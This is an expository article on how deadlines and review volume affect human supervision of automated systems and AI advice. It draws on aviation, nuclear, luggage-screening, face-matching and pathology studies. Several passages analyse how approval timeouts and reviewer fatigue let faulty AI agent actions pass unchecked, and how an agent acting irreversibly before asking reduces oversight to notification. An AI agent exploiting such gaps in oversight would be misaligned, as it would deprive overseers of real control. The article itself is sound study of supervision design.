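# Time pressure and response deadlines in human supervision of autonomous systems

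## Response windows, defaults and the time a supervisor needs

A person supervising an autonomous system watches for wrong actions among those the machine proposes or carries out. This takes time, and many systems allow only seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a system in combat aircraft that prevents collisions with the ground. When its computer predicts a collision, it gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning. The computer does nothing further if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre.

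There is a good case for going ahead without an answer in that cockpit, because a silent pilot may be unconscious and an aircraft that waits for a reply will crash. An AI coding agent that asks its user a question and carries on after 60 seconds without a reply follows the same rule, but its user may have left the desk, and waiting might only delay the work. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such arrangements since the 1970s in undersea vehicles, aircraft and power stations, and more recently in software. They study how well people judge when time is short, and what happens to the machine's errors when nobody answers in time.

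### Windows, defaults and reversibility

The *response window* opens when a person can first judge a machine's proposal or action. It closes when the system acts, or when nobody can prevent the effect any longer. The *default on silence* is whether the system proceeds, stops or keeps waiting if the person has not answered when the window closes. The ground-collision system proceeds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents inside companies. If a request to approve a sensitive action, such as permanently blocking a bank account, times out, that system instead terminates or holds the action, depending on how the organisation has configured it.

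A response window is long enough when the *time available*, set by the situation or the design, is at least the *time needed* for a person to notice, understand, decide and act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, expresses this comparison as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for a review. When the ratio is below one, a person cannot properly approve each action, regardless of the interface.

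*Reversibility* is whether somebody can undo a machine's action, how long they have to do so, and what it takes. It determines how much a missed deadline matters, so it belongs with the response window. A late correction is still possible if the machine deletes a file that the user can restore the next day, but not if it launches a missile.

### Where time pressure comes from

Designers create some deadlines themselves. A 60-second countdown on an approval prompt, for example, is a setting that someone can change to 600 seconds or remove. Designers know exactly how much time these deadlines allow, and if reviewers keep missing one, the easiest fix is usually to lengthen it.

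Physical events set other deadlines, which leave much less time. Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during an airliner's takeoff run. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should abort; at or above V1, the pilot should continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. Near that speed the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping and begin to stop. Designers can't extend this deadline, but they can reduce the time the pilot needs. The cockpit display in Inagaki's account reads "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message before acting on it. He proposed a display that would give the instruction directly.

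In experiments with two colleagues, however, Inagaki found that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than with a scheme that shifted authority between pilot and computer according to the situation. His mathematical model also divided authority, giving it to the pilot well below V1 and to the computer very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert was genuine. The model rests on assumptions about how harmful wrong and late decisions are in one particular manoeuvre, so it does not justify taking the decision away from people wherever time is short. It does show that a one-second window can be too short for a trained professional to use well, even with good information on the screen.

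Volume is the least visible source of time pressure, because it can limit a reviewer's time even when no single case has a deadline. A reviewer who must clear 480 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 60 seconds for each. The work may look *self-paced*, meaning that the person decides when to move on, but the quota makes it nearly as rigid as *system-paced* work, in which the machine sets the pace. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report a simulation in which operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators with 16 missiles performed significantly worse, and had a poorer grasp of the situation, than operators with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every two minutes or every four.

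A large number of requests may also weaken supervision by tiring the reviewer, even if each review is short. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and compares two safety filters for an AI agent. One asks the reviewer about five actions and the other about hundreds, most of them routine. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" without reading, so a dangerous action that comes late gets through. These results come from modelling, not from observing people, so they show how fatigue could cause failures but not how strong the effect is. If the mechanism is real, this reviewer needs fewer prompts, and a longer timer on each one would help little.

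Real systems often combine these pressures. In the ground-collision system, the terrain sets the final limit, but an engineer chose how long before impact the computer takes over. An earlier takeover would leave a larger safety margin but give the pilot less time to respond. It would also override more pilots who had the situation under control.

### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

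Under *management by consent*, the machine may act only after a person has agreed, while under *management by exception* it acts unless a person vetoes or overrides it. Cummings and colleagues explain that the Patriot air-defence missile system has a mode of each kind. In the semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, and in the automatic mode the operator has a limited period to veto one.

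Both arrangements fall on a scale that engineers have used for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, from fully manual work to a computer acting without human involvement. The table condenses these levels and adds what happens at each one if the person doesn't answer.

| Level | Division of work | If the person gives no answer |
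|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, a short list or a single suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | The computer acts first; it then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | The action has already happened |
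| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

Level 5 is management by consent. Level 6 is management by exception with a response window, which is where Inagaki places the ground-collision system. The machine's proposal and the screen that displays it can be identical at both levels, but the levels differ in what happens if the person doesn't respond. Inagaki notes that a common principle of cockpit design, that the human must always keep final authority, permits level 5 and rules out level 6. He rejects the principle as a universal rule, partly because people are most likely to need a machine's help when they have no attention to spare for instructing it.

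Level 6 can also save time. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, with the automation at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, while level 7, which drops the veto period and informs the operator afterwards, gave the lowest mental workload. A designer who considers only speed and workload therefore has reasons to choose a level above consent (level 5).

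The scale puts a veto period of two seconds and one of two hours on the same level, although only the longer one lets a person telephone a colleague. It also doesn't distinguish a request for approval that waits indefinitely from one that expires and cancels the action, as in the design for company AI agents above. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly that a single scale implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. He proposes treating the two as separate dimensions, so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. A fast, fully automatic process with a long veto period and a reliable undo function would combine them.

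Neither management by consent nor management by exception guarantees that anyone has judged the action. Under management by consent, a person may agree without having seen the problem. In a simulator study by Olson and Sarter (2001), *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, 30 pilots often did this, especially under time pressure. Under management by exception, the supervisor must also choose when to step in, a difficulty Dekker and Woods studied among air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Early on there may be little evidence that anything is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, much of the response window has passed.

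### What a deadline does to judgement

The *speed-accuracy trade-off* is the finding that people who must answer faster generally make more errors. Psychologists commonly model a decision as gathering noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Someone in a hurry lowers the threshold and so answers sooner, on less evidence. Accuracy is typically near chance when people have very little time, rises steeply as they get more, and then levels off. Cutting a review from ten seconds to five may therefore greatly reduce accuracy, while cutting one from ten minutes to five may not reduce it at all. The range of times over which accuracy rises steeply depends on the task, so designers have to find it by testing.

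An increase in a supervisor's errors can reflect a change in *sensitivity* (how well the person tells faulty output from sound output), *response criterion* (how readily the person calls output faulty), or both. Researchers separate the two using the hit rate, which is the share of faulty outputs the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs the person rejects. They convert each rate to the value on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. The usual index of sensitivity, d′, is the hit value minus the false-alarm value. The index of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the two values, so a positive c indicates reluctance to reject. The table applies these formulas to invented figures.

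| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Deadline; the person discriminates less well | 65% | 35% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Deadline; the person accepts more readily | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 | +0.6 |
| Deadline; the person rejects more readily | 92.5% | 40% | 1.7 | −0.6 |

A deadline reduces sensitivity when it cuts short the search for evidence, for example when the reviewer reads the summary but skips the log, or looks at only half of the image. A deadline shifts the criterion when the reviewer sees just as much evidence but defaults to whichever answer seems safer or takes less effort. When a machine's recommendation is on the screen, that answer is often "accept". *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when the output is wrong, can involve either change.

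The hit rate alone cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a greater readiness to accept. In the table, the person who has lost sensitivity catches 65% of faults and the person who has become readier to accept catches 60%, which would look the same in a small experiment. The false alarm rate is needed to tell whether a reviewer is guessing more or approving cases more readily. More time or clearer evidence can restore sensitivity, while changing the penalty for a wrong rejection or a wrong approval may correct a shifted criterion.

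The tendency to accept is stronger when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer using the criterion in the table's top row catches 40 faults but also stops 190 sound outputs, each of which may bring a complaint or a delay. By accepting more readily, the same reviewer stops only about 71 sound outputs but catches 30 faults. This can seem sensible to the reviewer, although the 10 extra missed faults may do far more harm than the complaints. An approval by itself also doesn't show which process produced it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that the amount of oversight varied with time pressure, among other factors, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

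### The chance of no timely answer

Before a deadline can distort an answer, there has to be an answer. The probability that none arrives in time is

P(time needed > time available).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a method for estimating how often people fail at critical tasks in nuclear plants, uses this expression as one of its two main terms. Both times are uncertain, so the method gives each a probability distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that the person has finished by time t, and let g(t) be the probability density of the time available. Then

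P(time needed > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt,

with the integral running over all positive times. In words, one takes each possible length of window, multiplies its likelihood by the chance that the person needs longer, and adds up the results. If a designer has fixed the window at w seconds, the integral disappears and the answer is simply 1 − F(w).

The commission recommends modeling the time needed with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Of the several distributions researchers compared, it best fit recorded completion times. Most crews finish near the median and a few take much longer, so the curve has a long tail on the slow side. The commission found too little information to recommend any one distribution for the time available, and it advises analysts to try several. Because the inputs are hard to choose, the commission also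 paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to gather experts' experience of estimating the two times.

The commission's other main term, Pc, is the probability that people make a mistake even though they have enough time. If Pt is the probability that they run out of time, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace. The extra errors caused by feeling rushed belong in Pc, and an analyst who leaves them out will underestimate the risk of a short window.

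### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person reviews the actions of a machine that is wrong in 5% of cases. Review times are lognormal with a median of 40 seconds and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time) of 0.6, so about 12% of reviews finish within 20 seconds, 75% within 60 seconds and 97% within 120 seconds. A reviewer who finishes catches 80% of the machine's errors and, for simplicity, never rejects a sound action.

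In one example, a reviewer has 60 seconds to veto each action before the machine proceeds. Of 10,000 actions, 500 are faulty. The reviewer finishes reviewing 375 of these in time, catching 300 and missing 75. The other 125 go ahead while the reviewer is still reading, so 200 faulty actions get through, or 2.0% of all actions. The commission's formula gives the same result. With Pt at 25% and Pc at 20%, a faulty action goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%. Since 5% of all actions are faulty, 40% of 5%, or 2.0%, are faulty and go ahead.

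| Arrangement | Uncaught errors, as a share of all actions | Sound actions lost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 5.0% | None |
| 20-second veto window, then proceed | 4.5% | None |
| 60-second veto window, then proceed | 2.0% | None |
| 120-second veto window, then proceed | 1.1% | None |
| Wait for the review, however long | 1.0% | None, but some are late |
| 60-second window, then stop | 0.75% | About 25% |

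With a 20-second window, the supervisor removes only a tenth of the machine's errors, although the same person would remove four fifths of them with unlimited time. An organisation could still truthfully report that a human had the power to veto every action. Because review times have a long tail, the average is a poor guide to setting the window. The mean review in this example takes about 48 seconds, but a 48-second window would cut off 38% of reviews. Letting 99% of them finish would require a window of about 160 seconds, four times the median.

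Stopping when the supervisor has not answered in time gives the lowest error rate, lower even than waiting for the review to finish, because it also blocks some errors that the review would have missed. However, it also blocks a quarter of the sound actions. Compared with a machine that proceeds after 60 seconds, it blocks 125 more errors in every 10,000 actions and loses about 2,400 sound ones, or 19 sound actions for each error. This matches the ratio of sound to faulty actions in the machine's whole output, because the actions that time out are blocked before anyone has finished sorting them. On these assumptions, stopping is the better default when an uncaught error does more than 19 times as much harm as a lost action. That may well be true of a bank transfer that the customer can resubmit, but stopping is not a useful option for the aircraft heading towards the ground.

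The example's largest omission is that people hurry and check less as the deadline approaches. Suppose every reviewer answered within the 60-second window, but only by skimming, so that a review caught 60% of errors instead of 80%. The share of uncaught errors would again be 2.0%. Every request would have a reply, so a manager who monitored only response rates would conclude that the window was long enough.

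The calculation also assumes that faulty actions take no longer to review than sound ones. If errors cluster in difficult cases, which take longer, more of them will fall outside the window than the table suggests. It also assumes that the reviewer is present when the request arrives. If the reviewer is in a meeting, the time needed has little to do with reading speed, and extending the window from 20 seconds to 60 will hardly help.

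Finally, the table treats every uncaught error as equally final, which is seldom true. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". If the user can undo an action for a day afterwards, the 60-second prompt is only the first chance to catch a mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows analysts to count on later recovery from a failed task only if the situation still permits a correction, some cue reveals the failure, somebody is responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time remains to act on it. If an AI agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks, the user cannot correct the error, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

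## Luggage screening experiments with 4.5 and 9 seconds per bag

Airport luggage screening is a convenient task for testing how deadlines affect judgement, because each decision takes only seconds, a bag either contains a weapon or does not, and software often gives the screener a recommendation. Fleck and Mitroff cite average airport inspection times of three to five seconds in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, so a laboratory limit of 4.5 seconds is realistic.

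In two experiments published in *Human Factors* in 2022, the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had participants search X-ray images of luggage, sometimes with 4.5 seconds per image and sometimes with 9. Participants worked unaided, with a highly reliable automated aid or with a less reliable one, and always made the final decision themselves. In Experiment 1, the aid's advice appeared before they inspected the bag. In Experiment 2, they inspected the bag first, then saw the advice and gave their final answer.

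The 4.5-second limit harmed the performance of people working without an aid in both experiments. It also harmed the performance of people with an aid when the advice came before they inspected the bag, but not when it came afterward. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

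*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rieger and Manzey's participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. A person who accepts every recommendation gets the same score as the aid. Since participants scored lower than the aid, they must also have rejected many correct recommendations.

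### What a hurried inspector leaves out

An earlier experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), recorded where 45 novices looked as they searched images of bags. Each image appeared whole for a fifth of a second and was then greyed out. Participants searched it by using the mouse to move a small window that uncovered about 6% of the picture at a time. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5. Everyone judged 240 bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife.

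For half of the bags, an aid gave its recommendation beforehand with a green or red signal. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in every 60 bags. The table's figures for people average their aided and unaided performance. Sensitivity here is a measure similar to d′, and a negative criterion means a readiness to call bags dangerous.

| Measure | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Aid alone |
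|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Criterion | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average time to a correct answer | 4.8 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Share of image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% | – |

The shorter limit made people worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones and less ready to call a bag dangerous. Missed weapons rose by about nine percentage points and false alarms by four. Some of the reluctance to call a bag dangerous may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted silence as "no weapon". Anyone who ran out of time on a dangerous bag was scored as missing the weapon. One participant in the 5-second group never correctly identified a safe bag by pressing a key, and let the time run out instead.

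People with 5 seconds per bag searched about 30% faster than people with 10, which was not enough to make up for having half the time. An inspector has to look everywhere to be sure that a bag is safe, but on safe bags the hurried group uncovered less of the image and gave its correct answers after about 4 seconds instead of 6.5. On dangerous bags, the hurried group uncovered about as much of the image as the other group but went over it more quickly and missed more weapons. Even the group with 10 seconds did not search the images exhaustively.

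Participants under time pressure were also worse at finding weapons in unlikely places. The researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons equally well wherever they were. With 5 seconds, they were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter. Focusing on the likeliest area is sensible when targets are where the inspector expects them, but smugglers have good reason to put weapons elsewhere.

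The aid did not improve accuracy, which was slightly lower with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and participants gave up searching safe bags sooner when they had it. The 5-second group did not depend on the aid more than the 10-second group did, although they were less sensitive than the aid and following it would have helped them. The 10-second group had little to gain from following it because they were more sensitive than the aid.

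### Medical images and faces

Rieger and Manzey later ran two experiments in which participants searched a simulated medical image for target letters. Time pressure again reduced sensitivity when people worked unaided, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. As in the luggage studies, the person and the aid together were less sensitive than the aid alone, regardless of time pressure.

The stable performance in that study is weak evidence of good supervision. Participants searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid, which suggests they were accepting its advice without checking it thoroughly. The aid needed no extra time and kept performance stable.

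In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave advice after people had made their own judgement, as in Rieger and Manzey's Experiment 2. They asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants had unlimited time to answer. After answering, they saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

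The advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. It helped most after the 2-second view, and final accuracy was almost the same in all three conditions (77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8%). People changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after seeing them for 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people had more wrong answers to change, so the extra changes need not mean that they trusted the system more.

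When the system was wrong, participants became less accurate after seeing its verdict. The drop was 44% of their initial accuracy after a 2-second view, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. These differences were not statistically significant, but each person saw only two system errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of viewing time. An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect such an effect. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Salatino and colleagues report that participants detected fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

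### Experiments in which a deadline helped

Rice and Keller (2009) found almost the opposite, according to the summary in Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations, and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. The deadline still made people worse at the search itself, but it also made them less likely to overrule good advice.

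*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated search for targets from a drone, in which both the deadline and the aid's reliability varied. People depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when reliability was low.

People can also keep complying with an aid after a tight deadline is relaxed. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had a tight deadline in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time, and performed just as well. This suggests they had learned from experience that the aid was worth following. Continuing to comply would be dangerous if the aid later became less reliable, which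 the experiment did not test.

Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and concluded that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. This is expected, since people who can find the target themselves lose less by ignoring the aid. It also helps explain why Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey found no benefit from time pressure in 2021. They note that their aid was only moderately reliable, their task was fairly easy, and the earlier experiments had used much stronger time pressure, which might have left people little choice but to depend on the aid.

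Those differences do not fully explain the disagreement, because Rieger and Manzey's 2022 experiments included a highly reliable aid and still found no overall benefit from the shorter limit. The most plausible remaining explanation is the severity of the deadline. In 4.5 seconds, people can search a fair part of a bag and form their own judgement, which they will sometimes follow instead of the aid's advice. They may be unable to form a judgement if they have much less time. No experiment here varied the deadline finely enough to show at what time limit this behaviour changes.

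### When overruling the aid is useful

Both sets of results follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and the aid is right in a share R of cases. The person overrules a share d of its wrong recommendations and a share w of its correct ones. Their joint accuracy is then

R(1 − w) + (1 − R)d.

This is higher than R, the accuracy of the aid alone, only if

(1 − R)d > Rw.

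To improve on the aid's accuracy, the supervisor must correct more errors than he or she introduces by overruling correct recommendations. This becomes harder as the aid improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to overrule by mistake. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a supervisor who caught every error would still lower accuracy by overruling more than about 5.3% of its correct recommendations.

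Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, illustrate how much accuracy depends on which advice people follow. If an aid is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33%, if they overrule only correct advice, to 100%, if they overrule only wrong advice. Schoeffer, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, considers people who cannot tell correct advice from wrong. They can raise their expected accuracy by following more of the advice, provided that the aid is right more than half the time.

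People supervising a system are often less accurate than the system alone, even when nobody is hurrying them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on detecting lies that did not compare deadlines, people advised by a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. Hua and colleagues' face-matching participants were 13.4 percentage points less accurate than the system. They must have wrongly overruled it in at least 13.4% of all cases, plus one more case for each of its errors they corrected.

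A deadline changes how often a person overrules an aid's wrong recommendations and how often they overrule its correct ones. In an example with invented figures, a person with ample time overrules 50% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. Under a tight deadline, the same person overrules only 10% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones.

| Aid's reliability | Aid alone | Person with ample time | Person under a tight deadline |
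|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 62.8% |

With the 95% aid, the deadline raises joint accuracy by 5.6 points. With the 60% aid, it lowers accuracy by 11.2 points, because the person no longer corrects most of the aid's many errors. On these figures, the deadline breaks even when the aid is about 83% reliable. The deadline makes the person overrule the aid less often, which improves accuracy only if the aid is more reliable than that.

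The example assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the aid is. They would presumably follow a better aid more often, but they do not seem to adjust enough. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) had 127 people make decisions with and without an aid, and compared their results with the best possible use of it. People fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which Rice and his colleagues found that a deadline helped.

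Accuracy can nevertheless rise under a deadline while the person catches fewer of the aid's errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the 95% accurate aid gets 50 wrong. With ample time, the person catches 25 of those errors and wrongly overrules 95 correct recommendations. Under the deadline, the person catches only 5 errors and wrongly overrules 19 correct recommendations. The deadline is better if all mistakes are equally harmful, but ample time is better if missing one of the aid's errors does more than 3.8 times as much harm as wrongly overruling a correct recommendation. That is quite likely for some errors in luggage screening, since a missed weapon may get onto an aircraft, while wrongly overruling a "no threat" recommendation usually means opening a suitcase.

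The results in the table also give little support for using tight deadlines to improve supervision. Wherever the deadline helps, the aid alone does better. An organisation that only wants higher average accuracy, and has an aid this good, could let the aid decide alone. If it keeps a person to catch rare, serious errors, that person needs to examine the case. A deadline that works by making people comply with the aid undermines that check.

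### Rare targets, real stakes and second chances

These tasks leave out the long stretches in which nothing happens. In the 2021 luggage experiment, a new bag appeared every few seconds for much of an hour, half of the bags contained a weapon, and the aid was wrong nine times in every 60. Real screeners see far fewer weapons. Fleck and Mitroff asked people to find tools among pictures of everyday objects. Participants who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. They had sped up even though there was no time limit, and were faster just before a miss than just before a successful detection. Experiments in which targets are common may therefore underestimate how many a hurried inspector would miss at work.

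The stakes were also low. Participants in the 2021 experiment received course credit or nine euros, missing a knife endangered nobody, and a false alarm did not delay any passengers, so it is hard to predict whether real consequences would make people more or less willing to overrule an aid. Professional screeners might also search more efficiently than novices, and their performance might suffer less when time is short.

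Participants in the 2021 luggage experiment could not revise an answer, because pressing a key brought up the next bag. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key that reversed their previous answer. When the target tools were rare, this group missed 27% of them at first but only 10% after corrections. In many of the initial misses, people had noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent". Fleck and Mitroff recommend that airport screeners be able to correct such errors at once, for example by rewinding the conveyor belt. A correction key would help the hurried participants in the luggage experiment less, because they could not have noticed a weapon in a part of the image they never uncovered.

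## Pathologists and other users of AI advice under time limits

Professionals might stick to their own judgement under a deadline better than the novices who searched images of luggage. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living, 25 of them qualified pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

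The participants looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires at least 25%. Counting every cell would take too long in routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

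Each participant first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate shown on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown, and the interface restricted what participants could do after time ran out. The AI was a working cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and very inaccurate on many of the others.

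### The weight of advice

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by how far a person moves towards it. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the *weight of advice* is

(F − I) / (A − I).

Zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that the person adopted it. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 32% has moved 12 of the possible 20 points, which is a weight of 0.6. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between zero and one:

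|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

In the example, this gives 12 / (8 + 12), again 0.6. The formulas differ when somebody moves away from the advice. A pathologist who goes from 20% to 10% after seeing 40% has a weight of −0.5 on the first formula and 0.25 on the second. The second formula can therefore show some reliance even when people's estimates simply drift over two weeks.

Participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. In a regression that predicted each final estimate from the person's earlier estimate and the AI's, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the coefficient for the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Moving up one experience bracket, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower, which would cancel the effect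 of the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports almost no change in average confidence, which was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

Giving the AI more weight was not necessarily a mistake. Working alone, the experts missed the true value by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. Somebody who combines two independent, unbiased estimates does best by weighting each in inverse proportion to its squared typical error. If the AI had been exactly as accurate as an unhurried expert, its ideal weight would have been 0.50 without the countdown and

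15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 0.56

with it. The real increase was about the same size. The AI's true accuracy may have been different, but a pathologist who knows that a ten-second look is unreliable has good reason to give a second opinion more weight. With the AI's help, the average miss was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so the deadline did less damage than it did to people working alone.

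The danger is that people also give weight to bad advice. Participants moved towards the AI's estimates even when these were worse than their own, though not as far.

### Nineteen abandoned judgements in each condition

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants abandoned a correct estimate to follow incorrect AI advice. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value. This happened in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and in 19 of 280 cases with it.

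The number of abandoned judgements can stay the same when pathologists give the AI's advice more weight, because it changes only when a final estimate crosses the 25% threshold. Suppose the true value is 35%, a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 15%. A weight of 0.48 on the AI's estimate gives a final estimate of 28%, and a weight of 0.54 gives 26.5%. The second is less accurate, but both are above 25%, so neither counts as an abandoned judgement. If the AI's estimate is 5%, the final estimates are 23.2% and 21.1%. The second is again less accurate, but both are below 25%, so both count.

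The matching counts also do not rule out an effect of the countdown. If all 560 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without this experiment revealing it. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because each expert made 20 of the judgements. Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance test on these cases because there were so few.

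They nevertheless suggest that time pressure made the errors from abandoned judgements larger. In those cases, the final estimate missed the true value by 19.4 points on average without the countdown and by 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so chance could easily account for it. Extra reliance on the AI could explain little of it anyway, because a rise of 0.06 in the weight given to the AI's advice moves an estimate by only three points, even when the person and the AI are 50 points apart.

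Some of the 38 abandoned judgements may have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. No participant judged the images a second time without it, so we cannot tell how many estimates near the 25% threshold would have crossed it anyway. Participants also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 29 times. The AI thus reduced the average error without clearly improving decisions at the threshold, which laboratories use to decide whether a sample is fit for testing.

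Pathologists do not usually face a countdown on each image. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines in a real laboratory come from the number of samples waiting. A pathologist there can spend three minutes on a hard sample and make up the time on easy ones, which the 10-second limit per image ruled out.

### Time before the advice and time after it

The pathologists could see the AI's figure while making their second estimate. In other systems, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and time pressure then has different effects depending on whether it comes before or after the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to reach an initial answer without the AI and the time they had to consider its suggestion. The tasks involved spatial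 reasoning and estimating counts.

Participants followed the AI more often when they had longer to consider its suggestion. This contradicts the common assumption that hurried people defer to machines, but it makes sense if changing an answer takes effort. Participants already had their own answer, which they tended to keep, and a short deadline left them little time to work out whether the AI's was better. The effect of cutting the time for the initial answer varied with the task.

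A hurried person may therefore keep whichever answer is already in place. For the pathologists, that answer was partly the number on the screen, while for the participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues it was their own first response. This explanation would also fit the luggage experiments, where the shorter time limit hurt aided performance only when the advice came before the inspection.

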